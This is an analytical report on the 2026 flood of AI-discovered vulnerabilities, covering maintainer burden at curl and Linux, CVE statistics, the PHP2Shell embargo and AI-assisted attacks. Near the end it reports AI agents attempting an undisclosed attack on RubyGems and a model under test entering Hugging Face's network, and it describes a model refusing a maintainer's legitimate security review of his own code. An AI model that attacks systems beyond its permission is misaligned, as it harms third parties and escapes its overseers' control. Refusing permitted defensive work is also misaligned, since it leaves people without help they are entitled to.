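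Publication can also expose a flaw before a patch exists, and this will become more likely when Anthropic shortens its deadlines in January 2027. Maintainers can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress, and Anthropic says it will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that are unusually hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure or internet protocol specifications.

When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. If the maintainer downgrades a flaw from high to medium, the period before publication therefore grows from 30 to 45 days. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, which may make up a large part of what maintainers receive.

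Whether a shorter disclosure deadline makes users safer depends on how often attackers would have found the flaw anyway and how much faster maintainers work when they have less time. If attackers often would have, a long period of secrecy mostly keeps users uninformed. If they rarely would have and maintainers are already working as fast as they can, a shorter deadline exposes users to attacks that might not have happened.

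Anthropic had not always kept to the old 90-day deadline. Garrity noted in June that ten findings had passed 90 days without publication and that another 168 would do so within a month. On 16 November, Anthropic said it was still holding back some high- and critical-severity flaws whose deadlines had passed, but did not say how many. It gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

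## 2026: The load on maintainers, vendors and vulnerability databases

In 2026, open-source maintainers received 5,087 reports from Anthropic, as well as others from independent researchers, start-ups and other AI companies running similar searches. Few projects have published figures on how much work this caused. The fullest account comes from Daniel Stenberg of curl, whose security team had accepted only one of the five Mythos Preview findings it received in May.

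### From worthless reports to good ones

By spring 2025, curl's bug bounty had run for six years and brought in 520 reports, according to totals Stenberg posted under the name bagder. The team had marked only 11 of them as "AI slop", or worthless model-generated text. The problem then grew quickly. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) put slop at about a fifth of that year's reports and real vulnerabilities at about 5%. The slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include a slop report that blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that never happened and contained debugger output the model had made up.

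The curl team stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. It also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system, which did not suit it, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the payments. Fewer reports came in at first, although Stenberg wrote in his 12 February newsletter that some slop was still arriving.

The lull had ended by late April, when Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate but that slop was no longer a problem. The team was again confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Models were getting better over the same months, so the end of the bounty can't explain the improvement on its own. But the rise in reports shows that many people would search curl for flaws without being paid.

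| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years to spring 2025 | 520, or 1.7 a week | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% | – | about 20% |
| 2026, before November | about 8 a week in April | 15% to 16% in April | about 43% | almost none since spring |

The April rate, an average of one report every 20 hours, comes from Stenberg's newsletter of 18 April. Based on the 2026 figures, roughly two reports in five were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs. These probably include duplicates and reports of behaviour that curl already documents.

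By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The project had published 188 CVE records in the 28 years up to May. Only 14 of the 81 came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Most of the others were therefore flaws that a tool such as AddressSanitizer cannot confirm, so a person had to judge them.

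### Why better reports take longer

A maintainer can reject a made-up report as soon as they see that the function in it doesn't exist. A technically correct report takes far longer, because the maintainer has to reproduce the problem, check whether the documentation allows for it, and decide whether an attacker could use it to harm anyone. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days. At eight reports a week, even an average of four hours each would take 32 hours, close to a full-time job.

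Fixing a confirmed vulnerability is usually quick, but the team also has to find out which version introduced the flaw, write a detailed advisory and agree on the wording with the finder, as Stenberg explained on daniel.haxx.se in May. Models have made some of this work easier by supplying working test cases, which used to be hard for finders to produce. They have also made reports much longer. Stenberg complains that a typical report now runs to hundreds of lines and repeats itself, regardless of how complex the bug is.

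Models are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. On 5 November, Anthropic's opt-in scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. After several days' work, the team accepted five (11%), all as low severity. It classed 36 (80%) as ordinary bugs, decided that three were not bugs at all, and rejected one whose proposed patch would have created the flaw it was supposed to remove. (VulnCheck's figure of six accepted out of 34 probably reflects an earlier stage of this review.) The acceptance rate was low partly because the team had begun to set a higher bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

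Of the 45 findings in this batch, 41 were correct, an excellent result by the older measure of whether a report describes something real. But the team then had 41 problems to fix, and 11 were still outstanding when Stenberg wrote about the batch. Many of the problems were theoretical. Models tend to find flaws in unusual combinations of options that no user has ever tried, so fixing them protects few people.

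A report can take up maintainers' time for months even after they reject it. In December 2025 the curl team fixed a bug in how curl checks website certificates. The bug mattered only for addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, so the team decided it was too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE number. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. According to Stenberg, MITRE repeatedly asked the team for its reasons between February and June before agreeing with it. The team cannot simply dismiss every low-severity flaw, because a reporter can appeal and another body could assign the number instead.

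Checking the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours, about a year's work for one person, and the company put the labour cost at $128,000. The half-hour figure is an assumption and is low compared with curl's experience.

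### How curl tried to cope

By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg also described the mental toll of a list of possible security problems that nobody had checked yet.

The team then accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected features, and no emergency arose. But the pause could only postpone the work. In his newsletter of 5 September, Stenberg mentioned an "extensive queue", most of it from AISLE, and said the team had to stop assessing reports for a few days to get a release out.

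One report that month from OSS Scanner, a service that later sent dozens of trivial findings, showed why the curl team couldn't ignore the queue. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the service to report a use-after-free error that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and rated it high, a level it had given to only two other flaws since 2021. Stenberg considered a successful attack very unlikely because it required so many conditions, but the team still brought its next release forward by two weeks. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

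Since 26 October, curl has required finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The policy gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw before users have the fix, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. Each report still takes as much work, so the policy will help only if enough outsiders volunteer. Stenberg described it as a survival measure and did not expect the number of reports to fall for several months.

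### Linux

Security reports have risen more steeply for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, than for curl. Its maintainers received five to ten a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to TechSpot (2026), roughly a twentyfold increase. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees its releases, suggested in his April announcement of version 7.0 that a steady stream of small AI-found fixes might be the "new normal" for a while (Torvalds, in *Linux 7.0* (2026)).

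By May, Torvalds was calling the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because of duplicates. People with similar tools find the same bugs, and because the list is private, they can't see that someone else has already reported them. In a message quoted by the technology news site Slashdot, he told finders to assume that others had found the same bug and to add something of value, such as a patch. According to new kernel documentation, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones. Maintainers also reduced the problem by deleting old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete telephone technology. That code had contained dozens of flaws with CVE numbers.

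The number of kernel fixes kept rising. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said more than a thousand vulnerabilities were patched in the kernel in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer who posts as gregkh, counted 2,308 kernel CVE records in the first half of the year, or about 385 a month.

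This work passes to the companies that package Linux for users. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, announced in September that it would move to a single two-week cycle for kernel updates. Until a patch is ready, it aims to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical as saying it made the change because AI has sped up the discovery of bugs and because the kernel project gives CVE numbers to thousands of bugs that may not be vulnerabilities.

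In November, Torvalds saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a Register report listed in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). He is well placed to judge the flow of patches into the kernel, but that is only one project, and curl received its batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities the same week. It is also hard to measure how much of the flow came from AI. The kernel asks contributors to label patches they made with AI help, but nobody had published the share by September, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

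### Vendors with security staff

Large vendors fixed far more flaws in single releases. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 in spring 2026, about 12 times the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in a two-week search earlier in the year. According to Stenberg's slides, Google fixed 127 flaws in Chrome that season, up from 30, and Oracle fixed at least 450 across its products. Microsoft fixed 167, close to its record at the time. Its monthly release in July fixed 622, nearly four times as many. Kroah-Hartman had counted only 843 CVE records for Microsoft in the first half of the year.

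Unlike curl, these companies employ people to check findings and can direct engineers to fix them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites Mozilla's AI-assisted process as an example of how a team can find and resolve hundreds of issues in one release cycle. By contrast, Stenberg describes open-source projects as understaffed, underfunded and overworked, and notes that the number of reports is growing much faster than the number of maintainers.

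The contrast has limits, because the number of flaws repaired does not show how many are still waiting. Microsoft could still have a long queue after fixing 622 flaws in July. Having staff also does not remove the pressure, as Stenberg's list of 28 projects dealing with the surge includes Firefox as well as volunteer projects.

### More than 100,000 CVE records

The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to The Register's count, which Hendrix and Faler report. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset drawn from the CVE catalogue, contains about 109,300 records for 2026 up to 5 December, compared with 47,800 for all of 2025.

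| Period | Records, 2025 | Records, 2026 | Ratio | High or critical, 2025 | High or critical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11,913 | 14,615 | 1.2 | 43% | 47% |
| April to June | 11,677 | 20,288 | 1.7 | 39% | 49% |
| July to September | 11,535 | 36,930 | 3.2 | 41% | 55% |
| October and November | 7,244 | 34,224 | 4.7 | 41% | 48% |

In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted about 60,000 records for the year and gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. It raised its forecast to 66,000 in June, but the actual total passed that in September. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000.

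Growth in the monthly total slowed towards the end of the period, from 22% in September to 14% in October and 1% in November. This fits Torvalds's view that the flood was peaking, but one flat month is weak evidence. The counts also go by publication date, which lags behind discovery by weeks or months. The slowdown could mean that people were finding fewer flaws, or that maintainers and the bodies that assign CVE numbers could not process any more. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) warns that a dip in published counts often means only that people were ill or on holiday.

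### The National Vulnerability Database

In April 2026, before most of this growth, NIST stopped trying to add scores and product lists to every record in its National Vulnerability Database and limited them to certain records. About 5,600 new records appeared that month and 17,200 in November, so covering every record would have taken about three times as much work in November as in April.

Defenders now depend more on what the assigner puts in the record. The assigner is often the product's maker, which knows the code best but may have reasons to play down a flaw. Some makers provide no severity score. The curl team, for example, doesn't think it can use CVSS well, so it refuses to use it and leaves the scoring to others.

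Most records still get a score. Epoch AI's data use the assigner's score, or one from an authorised third party if the assigner gave none. By that measure, 7.6% of the records from September to November had no score, compared with 6.2% in 2025. But because there are so many more records, those three months produced about 3,700 without a score, more than the whole of 2025. The loss of NIST's product lists may matter more, since a library administrator who reads that a component is faulty still has to find out which of the library's programs contain it.

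### AI or counting practice

A CVE total can rise because people find more flaws or because they give numbers to more of the flaws they find. The Linux kernel project, the third-largest source of records in 2025, is the usual example of the second cause. It began assigning its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and does so freely, on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". Jericho (2026), in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro*, notes that the project therefore knows that some of its records are not vulnerabilities.

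The kernel's CVE policy can explain only a small part of the increase in 2026. The total for the first half of the year was about 11,300 higher than in the first half of 2025. Even if the kernel had published nothing in early 2025, its 2,308 records would account for only a fifth of the difference. It had been publishing in bulk since 2024, so its actual contribution was smaller. The policy does increase the effect of AI on the total, because even a harmless kernel bug found by a model can get a CVE number.

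APNIC's summary of FIRST's mid-year report gives other causes: assigning bodies have been clearing old backlogs, more projects publish GitHub advisories, and there is more software. One new program, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, had 495 records in Kroah-Hartman's count for the first half of 2026, more than Oracle. Totals also depend on the counting method. Jericho counted 591 fewer records in 2022 than in 2021, while Epoch AI's data show nearly 4,800 more.

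None of these causes explains well why the monthly total tripled between April and November. Software does not grow that fast. A large backlog could raise the total for a month or two, but the rise continued for seven. If the increase had come mainly from assigners numbering trivial bugs, the share rated high or critical should have fallen, but it rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% in 2026. A change in who rates the bugs could explain some of that rise.

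The timing fits AI better, since much more capable models reached defenders from April onwards and the public soon after. VulnCheck had traced only 442 records to Anthropic by November, about 0.4% of the year's total, so most of any AI effect must come from vendors and researchers running their own searches. Greig (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers see AI changing both the types of flaw people find and how quickly they find them.

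The evidence from curl covers only one project but is more direct. The same small team judged the reports throughout, and it still confirmed 81 vulnerabilities after raising its standards during the year, so counting practice can't explain the increase. Every report it received in the last few months involved AI to some extent. AI was probably the largest cause of the rise in the whole catalogue after April, but nobody has measured its share, and the records don't reliably show how each flaw was found.

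### Disputed names for the surge

Hendrix and Faler found at least 25 names for the surge, including "vulnpocalypse", "Bugmageddon" and "patch flood". Some of the people who run the shared vulnerability records object to the more dramatic names. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a vulnerability response chief at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that a presenter at a CVE Program session had wanted to drop "vulnpocalypse" because "it's just not accurate". Cerkovnik added that flippant names make it harder to act on a serious threat, especially if they make the problem sound unsolvable.

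The objection is partly fair because a published record usually describes an old flaw that somebody has now found and often repaired. APNIC likewise warns that more vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean more risk. The people doing the repairs may find the dramatic names less exaggerated. Stenberg titled one part of the October talk "The drowning", but also noted in the slides that "these bugs already existed" and that fixing them is good.

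## Summer and autumn 2026: Installing patches, and what attackers did meanwhile

The 629 patches Anthropic had counted by November 2026 protected only users who had installed them. For most open-source software, nobody could count those users exactly, because anyone can copy and run a program without telling its makers.

How soon a patch reaches users depends largely on who runs the software. In October GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and manage code, disclosed a flaw that had existed since 2014 and had the highest possible severity score. Dowling (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that GitLab had already patched the copies it runs for customers. Organisations with their own GitLab servers had to install the update themselves, and until they did, an outsider could run commands on those servers without logging in.

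In the spring, the NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. By autumn the surge had arrived, and administrators had less time to deal with each update than before.

### What attackers learn from a patch

An attacker who compares the old code with the new, as in the library example, learns where the mistake is and what type it is. The attacker still has to work out how to reach the faulty code and build an exploit that gets past the program's other protections. That work used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and there were far more patches than people able to do it.

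Models can do much of this work, and many copies can study different patches at once. In ExploitBench, agents received the patch for each of 41 flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of them.

Real attackers have also been quick. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) gives two examples from this year. Someone tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code, nine hours after the public notice, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the gap was 20 hours. Neither example shows that the attackers used a model, but a library that installs updates once a week would have been too late both times.

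Madhavapeddy also cites Google's *M-Trends 2026*, which puts the mean time to exploit at −7 days, or a week before the patch. The mean was about 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and fell below zero in 2024. A few very early exploits can make the mean negative even if attackers usually strike after the patch. For example, if they exploited two flaws 55 days before the patch and eight others five days after it, the mean would be −7 days. Most of the decline happened before models could write sophisticated exploits, so AI cannot be the main cause.

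A shorter time to exploit matters because people install patches gradually. Suppose that the number of unpatched users halves every h days. The share still unpatched t days after the release is

2^(−t/h)

If the number of unpatched users halves every 30 days, an exploit that appears after 63 days will work against 23% of users, while one that appears after one day will work against 98%. Even if the number halved every week, 91% would still be exposed after one day. Administrators would have to install patches within hours to offset an exploit that arrives that fast.

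### Repairs in public view

In open-source projects, attackers may not need to wait for a patch's release, because maintainers often discuss and test a repair in public before they package it for users. To avoid revealing a serious flaw, maintainers can agree on an embargo, in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret until the patch is ready. Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes no longer give maintainers much time, because a model can find a flaw from only a rough hint about where to look.

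The argument comes from a flaw in cohttp, a web library that Madhavapeddy helps maintain for the programming language OCaml. Someone found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported it privately in August. It was a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder a website is meant to share. Before studying the report closely, Madhavapeddy asked models to look for that general type of problem in the affected code. Fable refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related problems, and Madhavapeddy's agent built a working exploit for a local test in under a minute.

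Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for review. A release would normally follow within a week or two. About ten minutes after the post, Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw.

The ten-minute gap is weak evidence on its own. Automated scanners constantly send websites requests like these, so the timing on one site could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy also points to the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, in which descriptions helped GPT-4 exploit known flaws, but that agent could probably look up public exploits. The DeepSeek experiment is more convincing. It suggests that someone who hears what kind of flaw a small library has can find it before the patch comes out. A rumour about a much larger program would leave far more code to search.

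Fable's refusal also shows a drawback of safeguards. They stopped a maintainer from examining their own code with the model, while an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek instead.

### Fixes that miss the released version

Some fixes are published but never reach users. Developers usually make changes in a project's main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next major version, but people run earlier releases that the project still supports. A maintainer has to copy each security fix into those releases too, which is called backporting.

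Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca Security, found that well-known projects often leave this step out. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he describes serious flaws that maintainers had repaired in the main branch but not in the latest release. Attackers can read about these flaws in the project's public history, and an administrator who has installed every available update is still exposed.

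The maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security flaw. Nisimi blames the amount of manual work, since only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some projects had set up backporting automation that they never used or that did not work properly.

Nisimi now scans for these gaps automatically and says the scans have returned thousands of results. Nisimi did not say how many fixes the scans covered, so the share that go missing is unknown, or how many of the results an attacker could exploit. The results still suggest that counts of patched flaws are too optimistic, because a count that records a flaw as patched when one fixed version comes out can miss other supported versions that still contain it.

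### PHP2Shell

The largest test of an embargo in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, traces the case back to 2024, when researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP that went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem long before the public did.

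According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, researchers at the security company Calif in August 2026 found two critical flaws in PHP that were more than a decade old. They were working through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cyber-security models. Calif built exploits that could take over a web server, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz confirmed the flaws. Dowling instead says Wiz found them by fuzzing with AI.

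If maintainers already knew of the bug, AI's main contribution may have been to show that someone could exploit it. This is a problem for projects with long lists of minor bugs. In 2024 it was reasonable to put off fixing a bug that no specialist could exploit, but a stronger model can later find a way to exploit it, and few projects have time to recheck every bug they put off. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, told Reuters that bug reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

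The foundation and the researchers planned to give the largest web hosts the fixes before publishing them on 21 October. The secrecy lasted about two months but failed before the planned release. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*), and word also leaked out. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. In the UK, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution, and banks and airlines in Japan also took services down.

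*PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day. These figures count attempts, and automated tools can send huge numbers of them without a single success.

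Officials had seen no successful attack by 22 October. Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster, and its vice-president said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". The Dutch agency also had no sign of active misuse. But a team at the security start-up Tolmo had built a working exploit in less than a day, so specialists were capable of the attack.

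By 26 October, days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there was still no sign of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Breaking into a decoy shows that the exploit works, but not that it has harmed anyone.

Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) made the most serious claim, that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and had entered a network connected to the US government. If this is right, attackers did real damage with the flaws within a week of the patch. The link to China is much less certain than the attacks on PHP themselves, and Whittaker's review of the case on 30 October does not mention the breach.

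Krazit considers the disclosure process a model of cooperation that broke down when it mattered most. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held and probably saved many servers. Their views are compatible, because two months of secrecy let large hosts prepare even though the last few days went badly. The case counts against Madhavapeddy's broader claim that embargoes have stopped working. Unlike the PHP fix, the cohttp fix was public before its release.

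It is unclear how much the embargo contributed to the mild outcome, because the flaws were also difficult to exploit and many sites had gone offline during the most dangerous hours. The danger did not end in October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Whittaker expected patching to continue for some time.

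In November another large flaw followed, this time in the programming language Java. Hendrix and Faler quote The New York Times as saying that government agencies and about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java. That figure does not show how many of those organisations had a system that an attacker could reach through the flaw.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

A large company may have thousands of systems to update and has to find out which ones contain each flaw. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to a CNBC report that Hendrix and Faler cite. If each contractor worked 40 hours a week at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, they would cost $4 million a week. Finding a serious flaw with the model had often cost a few thousand dollars or less.

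Even a well-funded organisation faces the risk that an update will break something. If each update has a 1% chance of causing a failure, an organisation that installs 20 a month has an 18% chance of at least one failure that month, and one that installs 60 has a 45% chance. Outages can therefore become more common as organisations install more updates, even if the quality of the updates stays the same.

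Testing an update first reduces this risk but leaves the system exposed for longer. Waiting to test is worthwhile if

p × L < s × C

where p is the chance of a break-in during the wait and L is what it would cost, while s is how much testing lowers the chance of a failed update and C is what a failure would cost. Say that three days of testing would cut the library's risk of a failed update from 5% to 1%, and that a failure would cost it $1,000. Testing then saves $40 on average. If a break-in would cost $20,000, the library should wait only if the chance of one during those three days is below 0.2%.

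When attackers needed weeks to study a patch, an attack in the first few days was very unlikely, so delaying installation to test the patch added little risk. Organisations can no longer safely assume this for servers that anyone on the internet can reach. On 1 December the NCSC urged organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few organisations can test an update thoroughly in that time.

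In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. They made people wonder whether the rush to patch was already causing damage, and Hendrix and Faler took them as a sign that it was.

The official explanations support this for only one of the five outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The FAA's outage, which led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, came from a network fault. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. A hurried update might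 still have caused another of the failures, since "network fault" doesn't explain why the network failed, but that is speculation.

### Whether attacks increased

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in Britain. By then people were finding and fixing far more flaws, but Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

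Others had reached a similar view in October. Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, titled its third-quarter review *Discovery ≠ Exploitation*. Hendrix and Faler also list an analysis by Dataminr, which monitors public data for signs of threats, questioning whether the feared wave of breaches was arriving. VulnCheck's figures also support this view, since it knew of attacks using only two of the flaws it had traced to Anthropic.

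The NCSC's annual report suggests that even hackers linked to governments often get in through flaws for which an organisation has not installed available patches. An attacker who can choose from thousands of known flaws on neglected servers has little need to find or buy a new one. AI is most useful to such an attacker for quickly searching many networks for these known flaws.

The attacks that the NCSC described in mid-November fit this explanation. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, noted more reports of intruders using AI agents (Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The attacks were fast and covered many targets, but they used simple, well-understood flaws. Whitehouse called this the "new normal" for background activity on the internet.

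On 24 November the NCSC went further in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, which are scaffolds originally built for authorised security tests, and ran them with cheap open-weight models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

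The agents tried one internet-facing system after another. According to an NCSC passage quoted in the *CTO at NCSC Summary* of 28 November, they caused downtime in some cases and in others gained a foothold from which agents or people could continue the attack. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, but none of the weaknesses was new, and the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. An agent might find in minutes a forgotten access key that people had overlooked for years.

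The most common framework was Artex. The FBI had warned that both criminals and government-backed groups were using it. Attackers reportedly also used it in October to compromise the European Commission. The Commission has confirmed that it suffered an attack involving AI, but the evidence for Artex's role comes from press reports.

The NCSC's two statements in November are consistent because they cover different things. The first was about whether attackers were exploiting more flaws in step with the surge in discovery, and the second was about how many attacks involved AI. The number of attacks involving AI could grow without any new flaws, partly because existing attackers had switched to agents. It also includes attacks that use weaknesses such as exposed keys, which are an organisation's own mistakes and never get a CVE record.

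Neither Martin nor Whitehouse says how large the rise is. Current frameworks make a lot of noise on a network and are easy to detect, so the NCSC may be seeing a larger share of these attacks than of quieter human ones. If future frameworks are harder to detect, reports could fall even if the number of attacks does not.

David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. In its annual report, the agency expects defenders to keep a structural advantage in the long run, because they control their own systems and can change them. The NCSC says standard precautions would have prevented nearly all the attacks seen so far.

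### Attacks using zero-days that AI found

Most of this evidence concerns known weaknesses. The greater fear is that attackers will use AI to find and exploit zero-days of their own.

PHP2Shell comes closest among the attacks by outsiders. There is good evidence that AI helped defenders uncover the flaws, and Amazon saw someone trying to use them before the patch. Whittaker suggests that the attackers got their head start either by stealing the details or by finding the flaws independently. If they stole the details, AI's part was helping the defenders find the flaws in the first place. If they found the flaws independently, they might have used a model, but no evidence of one has emerged. The attempt Amazon detected before the disclosure is also weaker evidence than a confirmed break-in.

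The break-in claimed by Corvin is different because it came to light after the patch. Unless the intruders got in before 21 October, they exploited an N-day.

AI agents have come closer than human attackers. In May, agents tried to steal users' access keys from RubyGems, a library of Ruby software, through a flaw unknown at the time. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, attribute the attempt to OpenAI's internal agents based on the public files the agents left behind, but do not know whether it succeeded. In July, a model under test reportedly found and used unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's network.

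None of these cases is a confirmed break-in by criminals or a government using a zero-day that their own AI had found. Such a break-in could still have happened without anyone recognising it, because investigators may not be able to tell from the exploit alone whether a person or a model discovered the flaw it uses.

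## April to December 2026: Attempts to shorten the delay

Since April 2026, AI companies, governments and open-source groups have tried to protect users before attackers can make full use of the new models. Some measures temporarily keep the strongest models away from attackers, and others speed up fixing flaws or installing patches. Few of them shorten the longest queue, which consists of findings that nobody has checked.

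### Project Glasswing and the value of a head start

Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that many companies would soon have similar models. It wanted the makers of important software to search their own code first. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

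Restricting the model delayed attackers' ability to search for the same flaws, but it did not shorten any backlog, and it added to the number of flaws the partners had to repair. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for about nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. After that, protection depended on those safeguards instead of on limiting access to a list of partners. The safeguards can also hinder defenders, as Madhavapeddy found when Fable refused to examine the cohttp library. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of the restrictions, but only if they have joined it.

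No company can enforce either kind of restriction on an open-weight model, so the head start ends when an open-weight model catches up. In July AISI estimated the lag at four months on its short hacking tasks and seven months on its cyber ranges. On one range, The Last Ones, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the strongest models even then. The estimate therefore applies to the best open-weight model. AISI has less confidence in the range results because it has only a few ranges.

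If that lag held, a freely downloadable model would match Mythos Preview's abilities between four and seven months after 7 April, or from early August to early November. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat such a large jump. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws in browser engines, so Mythos Preview's head start on that task was close to the short end of AISI's range.

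The difference between four months and seven is large. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on the first day, checking and patching it take 90 days, and the number of users without the patch then halves every 30 days. Half the users are still exposed after four months, but only about 6% after seven. The extra time helps only if somebody repairs the flaw, however, and most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched in November.

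Another head start began in November with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's defended Zero Energy network in every run. If the same lag holds, open-weight models would match its abilities between about March and June 2027. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also expects this during 2027.

### Repair by the code's owners

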